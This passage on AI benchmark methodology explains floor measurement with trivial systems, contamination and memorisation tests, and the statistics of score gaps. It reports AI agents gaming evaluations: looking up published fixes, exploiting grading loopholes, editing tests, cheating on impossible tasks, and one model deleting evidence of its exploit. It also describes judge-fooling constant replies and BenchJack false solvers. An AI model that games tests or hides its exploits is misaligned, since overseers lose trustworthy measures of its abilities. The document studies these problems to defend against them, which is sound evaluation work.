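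Chollet largely accepted the point. In his reply, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. This distinction is sensible because a stored strategy brings in information from before the test, while a better memory only helps the model use what it has learned during the game.

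The foundation now reports two scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting the higher score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

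With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels. Replaying stored solutions would also take few moves, because it requires no exploration. The foundation acknowledges a small risk that the 55 games it uses for company models could leak, since it has to send them to outside servers. But a system with stored solutions should have needed to remember much less of its earlier reasoning, so the large gap between Astra's two scores is some evidence that it was working the games out. ARC Prize also found that Astra's notes tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans as it played.

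The other 55 hidden games provide a check that doesn't depend on outside servers. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that can run offline. That makes a leak a less likely explanation for the score. But competitors could build systems specially for this kind of game, so the result is weaker evidence of general competence than a similar score from a model not adapted for such games.

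## Can a system score well without doing the task?

Before testing a capable system, a tester can run one that cannot have the skill. Its score is the test's *floor*. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, for example, wanted to know how often a player pressing random buttons would solve each level. For a constant answer on a multiple-choice exam, the tester can work out the floor on paper. She usually has to measure it when an agent browses websites or edits a database and a program or another model grades the result.

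### A constant reply

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" to three benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. This program returns the same text whatever the instruction, and the text answered none of the instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model replies to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 chooses between each reply and one from a reference model. The null model's win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored slightly above the best model on Arena-Hard-Auto (83.0 against 82.6) and clearly above it on MT-Bench (9.55 out of 10 against 8.96).

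Most constant replies don't work nearly this well. Replies that only praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text confused the judge about which parts of its input were the replies, and the researchers improved it by trial and error. A tester who had tried only a few obvious constant replies would have estimated the floor at near zero. Any trivial system's score is therefore only a lower limit on the best one's score.

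New questions wouldn't have helped either. Zheng and colleagues treated the test's instructions as secret and tuned their text on a different, public set. This worked because the text exploited the judge, which was the same for every instruction.

The judge in these experiments was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. A text tuned to one judge may fail with another, so a null model might not score 86.5% today. But the general weakness has persisted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports eight kinds of flaw across ten popular agent benchmarks, including replies that manipulate the judge. Testers should run the null model again whenever they change the judge or its instructions.

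A program that always returns the same output can also pass tests of computer code. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a tester checks it only on random negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass, however many numbers she draws. The paper also found a less extreme version of this problem in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips. KernelBench filled its inputs with random values but never varied their shape or memory layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

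### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

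*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a recount in which doing nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. That is 4.3%, slightly below the earlier figure of 6%, which would be about seven tasks. The difference may be due to definitions, since the recount includes only tasks that require neither a database change nor any particular words in the reply.

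Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. It passes the same 38% of airline tasks on every attempt, so the share it passes every time is still 38% after a thousand attempts. For an agent that tries to do the tasks, that share usually falls with repetition. If it passes each task with probability 0.6, independently on each attempt, it passes 36% of tasks twice in a row and 13% four times in a row, so it would rank below the do-nothing agent on consistency.

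New tasks do expose the do-nothing agent. If the tester could draw tasks independently from a large supply with the same mix, the agent would pass ten in a row about once in 16,000 tries. The tester could also pair each impossible request with a possible one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and award the point only if the agent handles both correctly. The do-nothing agent would then score zero. This method, also used with the red and green cards, keeps the impossible requests, which test something useful.

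In a few τ-bench tasks, the grader checks only whether the reply contains certain words, so an agent can also pass by printing the whole database. Zhu and colleagues put these at 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. They also found that the judge in WebArena, a test of using websites, accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer.

### A script with no model

Sometimes a trivial system scores well because the software around the model does the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points, while a script with no language model averaged 96.8.

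The researchers traced this to two causes. The harness retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the list, which left almost nothing for the model to decide. The scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report on it, but did not compare the records with the true ones. When they gave the scorer forged submissions, a list of invented records received 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct list, and an empty list received 0.648.

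Both the harness and the scorer had to be fixed. With the original harness, seven models submitted identical data, so even an accurate scorer ranked them equal. When the models controlled their own submissions but the old scorer remained, a Llama model received 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. After both repairs, eight models that had been hard to tell apart had average scores ranging from 0 to 0.974.

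The data in ComtradeBench came from random seeds, yet these fresh items gave no protection. But scorers that grade purely on form seem to be unusual. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues surveyed nine benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench used one. When they corrupted one of the database changes in a τ-bench run, for example, the scorer gave the run zero.

Trivial systems can also test an explanation of why models fail. In one experiment on the same benchmark, the service cut the agent's quota of requests partway through, and three models collected between 4.6 and 8.7 percentage points fewer records than under steady conditions. A script that always retried a failed request lost 9.6 points, so most of the models' loss probably came from the quota itself rather than from coping badly with growing pressure.

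### Random keys and missing input

*CogArena*, by Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Half of the score depends on whether the agent's choices show patterns typical of people, and the rest on accuracy and on finishing the experiment. The researchers tested an agent that presses a random valid key on every trial, running it ten times on each experiment. It averaged 31.3 points out of 100, partly because it always finished and so earned full marks for completion. None of the four inexpensive models they tested finished as reliably, and one averaged only 26.4 points.

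The researchers also used the random agent to improve their scoring. In one experiment, players combine elements to discover new ones, and an early version of the scoring gave credit for favouring elements that lead to many combinations. Random play earned this credit too, so they dropped the measure. They also tightened two other measures in that experiment and replaced one in a different experiment. In the current version, the random agent passes each measure in fewer than half of its sessions.

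Scoring below random play can also be a sign of a fixed strategy. In the foraging experiment, a player gathers rewards from a patch that gradually runs out and must decide when to move on. All four models averaged between 25 and 30 points, while random key presses averaged 32.6. The models almost always gave the same answer, choosing to stay on 96% of decisions, whereas random key presses sometimes made the player leave. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its only session, so the task was not too hard for all models.

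Another way to measure a floor is to give a capable model only part of the input. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 the MMBench questions without the images. For a multiple-choice exam, the tester can hide the question and show only the options. If a model still picks the right one of four options 40% of the time, the options contain clues, and the floor should be 40% instead of 25%.

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. And a score of 25% without the question doesn't rule out every clue, because some clues depend on both the question and the options. For example, the right answer may tend to repeat a word from the question.

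The result can also be hard to interpret when the missing part had several uses. Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots from four of their experiments, leaving the models with only the text of the page. Scores fell by 31% to 53%. They fell by 48% on average where the images carried the content, and by 40% where the content was text. The models seem to have needed the screenshots to navigate the page, so the fall is weak evidence that they were reading the images.

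### Answers looked up during the test

An agent with internet access may find the answers to a published test while taking it. Unlike memorisation during training, this can happen even if the test appeared after the model's release. Running a trivial system won't reveal the problem, since finding the answers may take considerable skill, so the tester has to look at what the agent did.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, searched the centre's past agent tests for cheating. They count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, even if the model breaks no stated rule. The table gives the share of all runs that they found had passed by cheating.

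| Benchmark | Type of task | Looked-up answers | Loopholes in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by hacking | 0.3% | None reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a known security flaw | None reported | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks each, and CAISI found five passes through loopholes, all by o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All fourteen models in the Cybench review tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the originals before marking the work. The low rates therefore reflect good test design as well as the models' behaviour.

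CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the review worked:

1. Three language models read the complete log of a run, including every message and every use of a tool. They also receive the run's score and the intended solution.
2. They compare the log with a list of known forms of cheating, which includes examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
3. Each reviewer gives any suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages.
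4. The system averages the confidences and reports a case if the average is at least 5.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers raised many false alarms when they didn't have the intended solution, particularly on hacking puzzles, where legitimate solutions can look strange.

People then checked every successful case. This removes false alarms from the count but can't add cases the reviewers missed, so the rates are lower bounds. A tester can estimate an upper bound on the missed cases by reading a random sample of the unflagged logs. If she reads 300 and finds no cheating, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged logs contain cheating that she would recognise. The arithmetic is the same as for a strategy with p = 0.99.

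Later reports give much higher figures. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the published fix. CAISI's figures are shares of all runs, not just successful ones, and the model and benchmark also differ. These differences in method can't explain the whole gap, but they make it impossible to say how fast the behaviour has grown.

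A model that looks up a fix might have been able to write it anyway, so the share of looked-up answers doesn't show how much the score is inflated. To measure that, the tester can run the same tasks with and without access to the fixes. Jain reports that scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the software's stored history. CAISI's *Background* describes a similar test by the company Scale AI, in which blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. Blocking access can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents install software and visit approved sites in security tests.

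A sudden rise in score on only one test can be the first sign that a system isn't doing the task as intended. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Martin recalls that a model in training at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. It hadn't improved similarly on other benchmarks. The evaluation team found that it was getting reference solutions from the software's stored history, from GitHub and from elsewhere on the web. Practice on that type of task could also have caused an uneven rise, so the team couldn't identify the cause from the scores alone.

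Testers can also build tasks that cannot be solved honestly, like the exam with unanswerable questions and a random key. CAISI describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

### What an attacker could score

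Log review is used to find cheating that has already happened. A team at Berkeley instead tested how well a system could score by cheating alone. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April the team's program, without solving any of the tasks, scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last.

The later paper by Wang and colleagues extends the audit to ten benchmarks and describes the tool, BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's software, list its weaknesses and build a false solver that scores as highly as possible. The false solver must go through the benchmark's official procedure, using only the information and actions available to a real model during the test. The false solvers got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. In some cases the agent could access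 the answers, and in others the grader relied on results that the agent could alter.

This shows that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of skill unless the tester has some other reason to think the model didn't cheat, though it doesn't show that any model on a leaderboard has cheated. Drawing more tasks wouldn't help much, because a false solver that controls the grader can pass all of them.

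Wang and colleagues argue that testers should look for such flaws before a test instead of relying on logs afterwards, because automated reviewers miss cases and one model deleted the evidence of its exploit. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, their repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. However, the same tool found the flaws and checked the repairs, so a different attacker might still find exploits. It seems sensible to repair the known flaws first and then review the logs for new ones.

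### Setting the floor

A tester can set the floor for a new benchmark by running these systems through the same harness and grader as the real candidates:

- an agent that does nothing, and one that gives an empty reply
- the most common correct answer or, if a language model is the judge, a range of constant replies that includes attempts to manipulate it
- an agent that chooses a random valid action at each step
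- a capable model with the question, the image or another essential part of the input removed
- a simple script with no language model

She should also give the grader forged submissions, including invented results and a false report of success. If agents can run code or reach the internet during the test, she also needs to run an attack like BenchJack's.

An agent that always does the same thing needs only one run per item if the grader is consistent, since a repeat would give the same result. Only testing it on more items makes the estimate of its score more precise. For an agent that acts at random, more runs and more items both help. If it passes about 10% of the time, estimating that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 860 independent trials. Rarer passes can require even more trials. Confirming with the same confidence that random play solves a level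 less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The floor should be the highest score that any of these systems gets, excluding deliberate attacks, since the flaws they exploit should be repaired instead. If the evaluator tries many constant replies and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck, just as a developer's best score from many submissions is. She should test that reply again on new items and use the new score.

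An evaluator who reports a score s should also report the floor f, which is the trivial system's score. It can also help to report (s − f)/(1 − f), which is 0 at the floor and 1 for a perfect score. Suppose a system has the skill for a share k of the items and does no better than the trivial system on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)f, and solving for k gives the formula. With a floor of 40%, a score of 70% becomes 50%. On CogArena's points scale, this adjustment lowers the best of the four inexpensive models from 58.6 to 40 and GPT-5.4 nano from 36.1 to 7.

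The formula can mislead when a system that attempts the tasks fails the ones that a do-nothing agent passes. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that handles every possible request correctly but wrongly grants every impossible one would score 62%, which the formula turns into 39%. The formula would give 0% to an agent that refuses everything. Reporting the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes separately from the rest is clearer. The first agent would then score 0% on those tasks and 100% on the rest, while the agent that refuses everything would score the reverse.

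## What does a lower score on fresh or altered questions show?

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a published test can give it questions it hasn't seen and compare the two scores. If the model gets 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, the difference may be due to memorisation, harder new questions or chance. The tester has to account for the last two before she can conclude that the model memorised the test.

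### New questions written to match the old ones

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a fresh version, GSM1k, written by people hired by the data company Scale AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any question on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

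The largest drops on the new questions were about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The models with large drops could still do much of the task. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but solved more than half of the new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to give a higher probability to text they have seen before. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model had one of the largest gaps although it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Even if no test questions leak into the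 training data, a developer can create a gap by training on very similar questions or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K.

### New names and numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They then generated 50 variants of each question, which made 50 sets of 100 questions, each set containing one variant from every template.

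GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models and introduced a second dataset, GSM-NoOp, whose questions include a statement that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

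| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% (± 2.9) | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% (± 3.0) | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% (± 3.4) | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% (± 2.6) | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% (± 1.9) | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% (± 1.8) | 77.4% |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the 50 sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate the steps they saw in training. The models tested are now more than two years old, and the study has since drawn several detailed criticisms.

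### Questions newer than the model

A tester can also use questions published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, keeps collecting programming contest problems and records when each was published, so testers can score a model separately on older and newer problems. An early analysis found that one DeepSeek coding model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release.

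A recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new to the model. Developers don't always disclose when their training data ends, and contest writers sometimes reuse old ideas. A lower score on recent problems may also mean that the contests have become harder. The tester can check this by giving the same problems to models whose training data ends at different times. If every model scores lower on problems from September onwards, those problems are probably harder. If each model's score falls only on problems published after its own training data ends, harder problems are unlikely to explain the drop.

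### How large a gap can chance produce?

A model with a true accuracy of 80% will rarely get exactly 400 of 500 questions right. The standard error of its score, or the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the tester compares this score with one on 500 unrelated new questions, both scores have chance errors. The variances of these errors add, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. About 95% of gaps due to chance are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so a gap of less than about five points could easily be due to chance.

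A test of this size will also miss many real gaps. If the true gap is five points, the measured gap will fall below the threshold about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester needs about 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions. GSM8K's test set and GSM1k are both larger than this. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error on the gap between them is about three points, so the 8-point drops are too large to explain by chance.

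A change in score on a small test may be due to chance. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions and tested six models. The average score fell by 5 points on paraphrases and by 7 when the questions described things indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points on the paraphrases. With 100 questions in each set and an accuracy of 60%, two independent scores can differ by up to 14 points by chance. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, so they may have suited it better than the other models.

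*Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formula for the standard error often greatly understates the uncertainty on small tests. For example, if a model gets none of 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 9% would get the same result about one time in 17.

### Pairing each question with its variant

When every new question is a variant of an old one, the tester can compare them in pairs. The gap between the old and new scores comes only from pairs where the model gets one question right and the other wrong.

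Suppose the model gets both questions right or both wrong in 460 of 500 pairs. In the other 40, it gets only the original right in 28 and only the variant right in 12. Its score is therefore (28 − 12)/500, or 3.2 points, higher on the originals. A gap of that size would be unremarkable between two unrelated sets of questions. But if the variants are no harder and memory plays no part, each of the 40 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, and 40 coin flips produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 only 1.7% of the time.

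If a fraction d of n pairs disagree and there is no true gap, the standard error is √(d/n). Here it is √(0.08/500), or 1.3 points, so pairing halves the margin of error from five points to two and a half. The benefit depends on the model's consistency. If its results on the two versions were independent, 32% of the pairs would disagree and pairing wouldn't help.

### One set of variants is a random draw

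Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised that scores varied so much between sets that differed only in names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that this variation is expected from a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. If a model has an 82% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets will typically differ by about 17 points. The actual variation was slightly smaller, probably because every set used the same 100 templates, and a template that was easy in one set was usually easy in the others.

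A tester who generates only one set of variants could therefore get a score several points too high or too low. Averaging over many sets reduces this error, but the original questions are also only one set. Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the variants, a gap of 3.7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such gaps as if the original score were exact and only the average of the 50 sets were uncertain. That average has a standard error of 2.6/√50, or 0.36 points, so the gap appears to be about ten standard errors. But if the originals are another draw from the same templates, their score also has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the gap is only 1.4 times that. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

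Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, although they prefer their own assumptions. They also point out that 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. But every model answered the same 100 original questions, which weakens this evidence. If those questions happened to contain easier numbers, most models would have done better on them.

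Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. They fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the templates 2,000 times. The change in score was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, though chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level. The other twelve models' scores may also have changed slightly, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

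### Were the new questions harder?

Drawing more questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for the new questions being harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template comes from a question about a total of 62 toys, but it produces only totals between 100 and 500, so it can never generate the original question. A post in ICLR Blogposts estimated how often two small models would do all the arithmetic in this template correctly. Phi-3.5-mini would succeed 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original's and 82.1% of the time with the template's own ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than a point, and its score hadn't dropped. Because this is only one template, it shows only that larger numbers could explain the gap.

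Długosz and colleagues found that numbers were larger across the whole dataset, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion. When they adjusted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also asked models to write a short program to do the arithmetic, and Phi-2's drop disappeared. Phi-2 had apparently set up the calculations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

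The irrelevant statements raise a similar problem, because a reader may reasonably think they matter. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original GSM-NoOp questions weren't available, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 kept only the 117 whose added statements it judged irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a statement that officials had later reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers.

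Before this filtering, the questions reproduced the large drops of 2024. After it, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was in both studies, so the change can't be due only to better models. But the filter may have made the test too easy. Opus, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. A sample of 117 could also miss a drop of a few points. Still, the result is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop.

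School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about leading models, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly can't show much of a gap between its scores on familiar questions and on fresh or altered ones. Harder hidden tests are more informative. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games show that a 2026 model can do well on material its developers had not seen.

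### Checking the difficulty

The simplest way to check whether the new questions are harder is to give both sets to people. Zhang, Da and colleagues showed people four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k and paid them to spot the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. So the new questions don't seem harder for people, but 14 people are too few to detect a small difference. Two sets that are equally hard for people may also differ in difficulty for models.

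A more direct way to check whether the old and new questions are equally hard is to test models that can't have seen the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested two models whose training data predates GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. But both models were weak, and if a model can solve few questions in either set, its scores are poor evidence of the sets' relative difficulty.

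*ConStat* (2024), by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, uses a larger group of reference models. Suppose that reference models scoring 70%, 80% and 90% on the old questions score 65%, 75% and 85% on the new ones. The new questions are then about five points harder for models in this range. If a suspect model drops from 90% to 78%, difficulty explains about five of the 12 points, and the other seven need another explanation. *ConStat* fits a curve through the reference models' scores because a change in difficulty may affect weak and strong models differently. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling.

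This comparison works even if one set is harder than the other, but it depends on the choice of reference models. If they had all seen the old test too, their scores would be similarly inflated, and the suspect model would look normal. The seven-point excess also doesn't prove a leak, since practice on very similar questions could produce it.

### When memorisation leaves no gap

Memorisation can also raise a model's score on altered questions, so the gap between its scores on the original and altered questions may understate the effect of memorisation. Singh's experiment with private facts shows how much of that effect a tester would miss. The table gives the percentage points that exposure to those facts added to the score.

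| Model and task | Original | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

On Gemma's database tasks, a tester who compared scores on the originals and paraphrases would have seen a gap of only about 0.4 points and might have concluded that the model was clean. Restructured tasks would have revealed about half of the inflation in that row, somewhat more than half for Mistral on Python, and none in the other two rows. These models had learned a fact that every version of the task required, so their advantage probably carried over to altered versions more easily than if they had memorised only a question's wording.

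Sun and colleagues tested twenty ways of altering questions and found no reliable remedy among them. They measured two properties of each alteration. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model's result, right or wrong, stays the same when the question is altered. *Resistance* is the share of altered questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals. Ideally, both are close to 1. The table gives averages over ten models for the MMLU knowledge test, with resistance measured after three rounds of training on the test questions.

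| Change to the question | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Typing errors | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Options reordered | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Six changes combined | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| New question testing recall of related facts | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Small changes to the questions gave almost no protection, and the most protective changes produced a noticeably different test. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added "in the United States", which made the original answer wrong. Some of the loss of fidelity was unrelated to difficulty. Reordering the options alone changed 19% of the results, so these models must have been guessing on many questions or choosing partly by position.

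Resistance can also be misread. A model that trains on a set of mathematics questions may get better at mathematics, which will change its results on the altered questions for a legitimate reason. Neither measure distinguishes this improvement from memorisation.

### A model that could finish the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation more directly by checking whether a model could finish a question after seeing only the beginning. They were trying to explain a strange result about Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers had trained these models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Their mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

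Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring out its ability, or it might have memorised the test questions. They first gave models the opening 60% of each question and counted how often their continuations matched the rest exactly.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
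| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a selection from the MATH competition problems. One of its questions begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. When given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2% and Llama 1%.

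The dates help to rule out the possibility that Qwen2.5 completed the 2024 questions only because competition questions are predictable. The model appeared in September 2024, between the two AIME contests in the table. If predictability were the only reason, it should have completed some of the 2025 questions too. Endings were easier to guess when the models saw 80% of each question, and Llama then completed 10% of AIME 2025. A tester therefore needs new questions as a baseline for this method as well.

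A model that remembers a question may also be able to solve it. Qwen2.5 also did well on recent mathematics tests whose wording it couldn't complete from memory, so its MATH-500 score probably reflects both memory and skill.

### Random rewards

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiments, rewarding correct answers, wrong answers, answers chosen by a coin flip, or answers that matched the model's most common mistake. Rewarding coin-flip answers and rewarding common mistakes both noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain only made up for the chat format used in training, which had lowered the model's initial score. Without that format, the untrained model already did about as well.

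For comparison, they wrote an item generator called RandomCalculation. It builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions have between 1 and 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. Many answers are long decimals that a model would almost never get exactly right, so the reward gives partial credit. If the model answers a and the correct value is b, the reward is

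r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the error relative to the answer.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, first using five-step problems and then, in a separate run, ten-step problems. When rewarded for correct answers, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a marginal gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

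Wu and colleagues explain how random rewards could help a model recall answers. The training method limits how far each update can raise or lower the probability of a *token* (a word or part of a word) to about 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore move only to between 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, so the method restricts only decreases. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even likelier. If the model has memorised an answer, the tokens in that answer are already likely, so training makes the model more likely to recite it.

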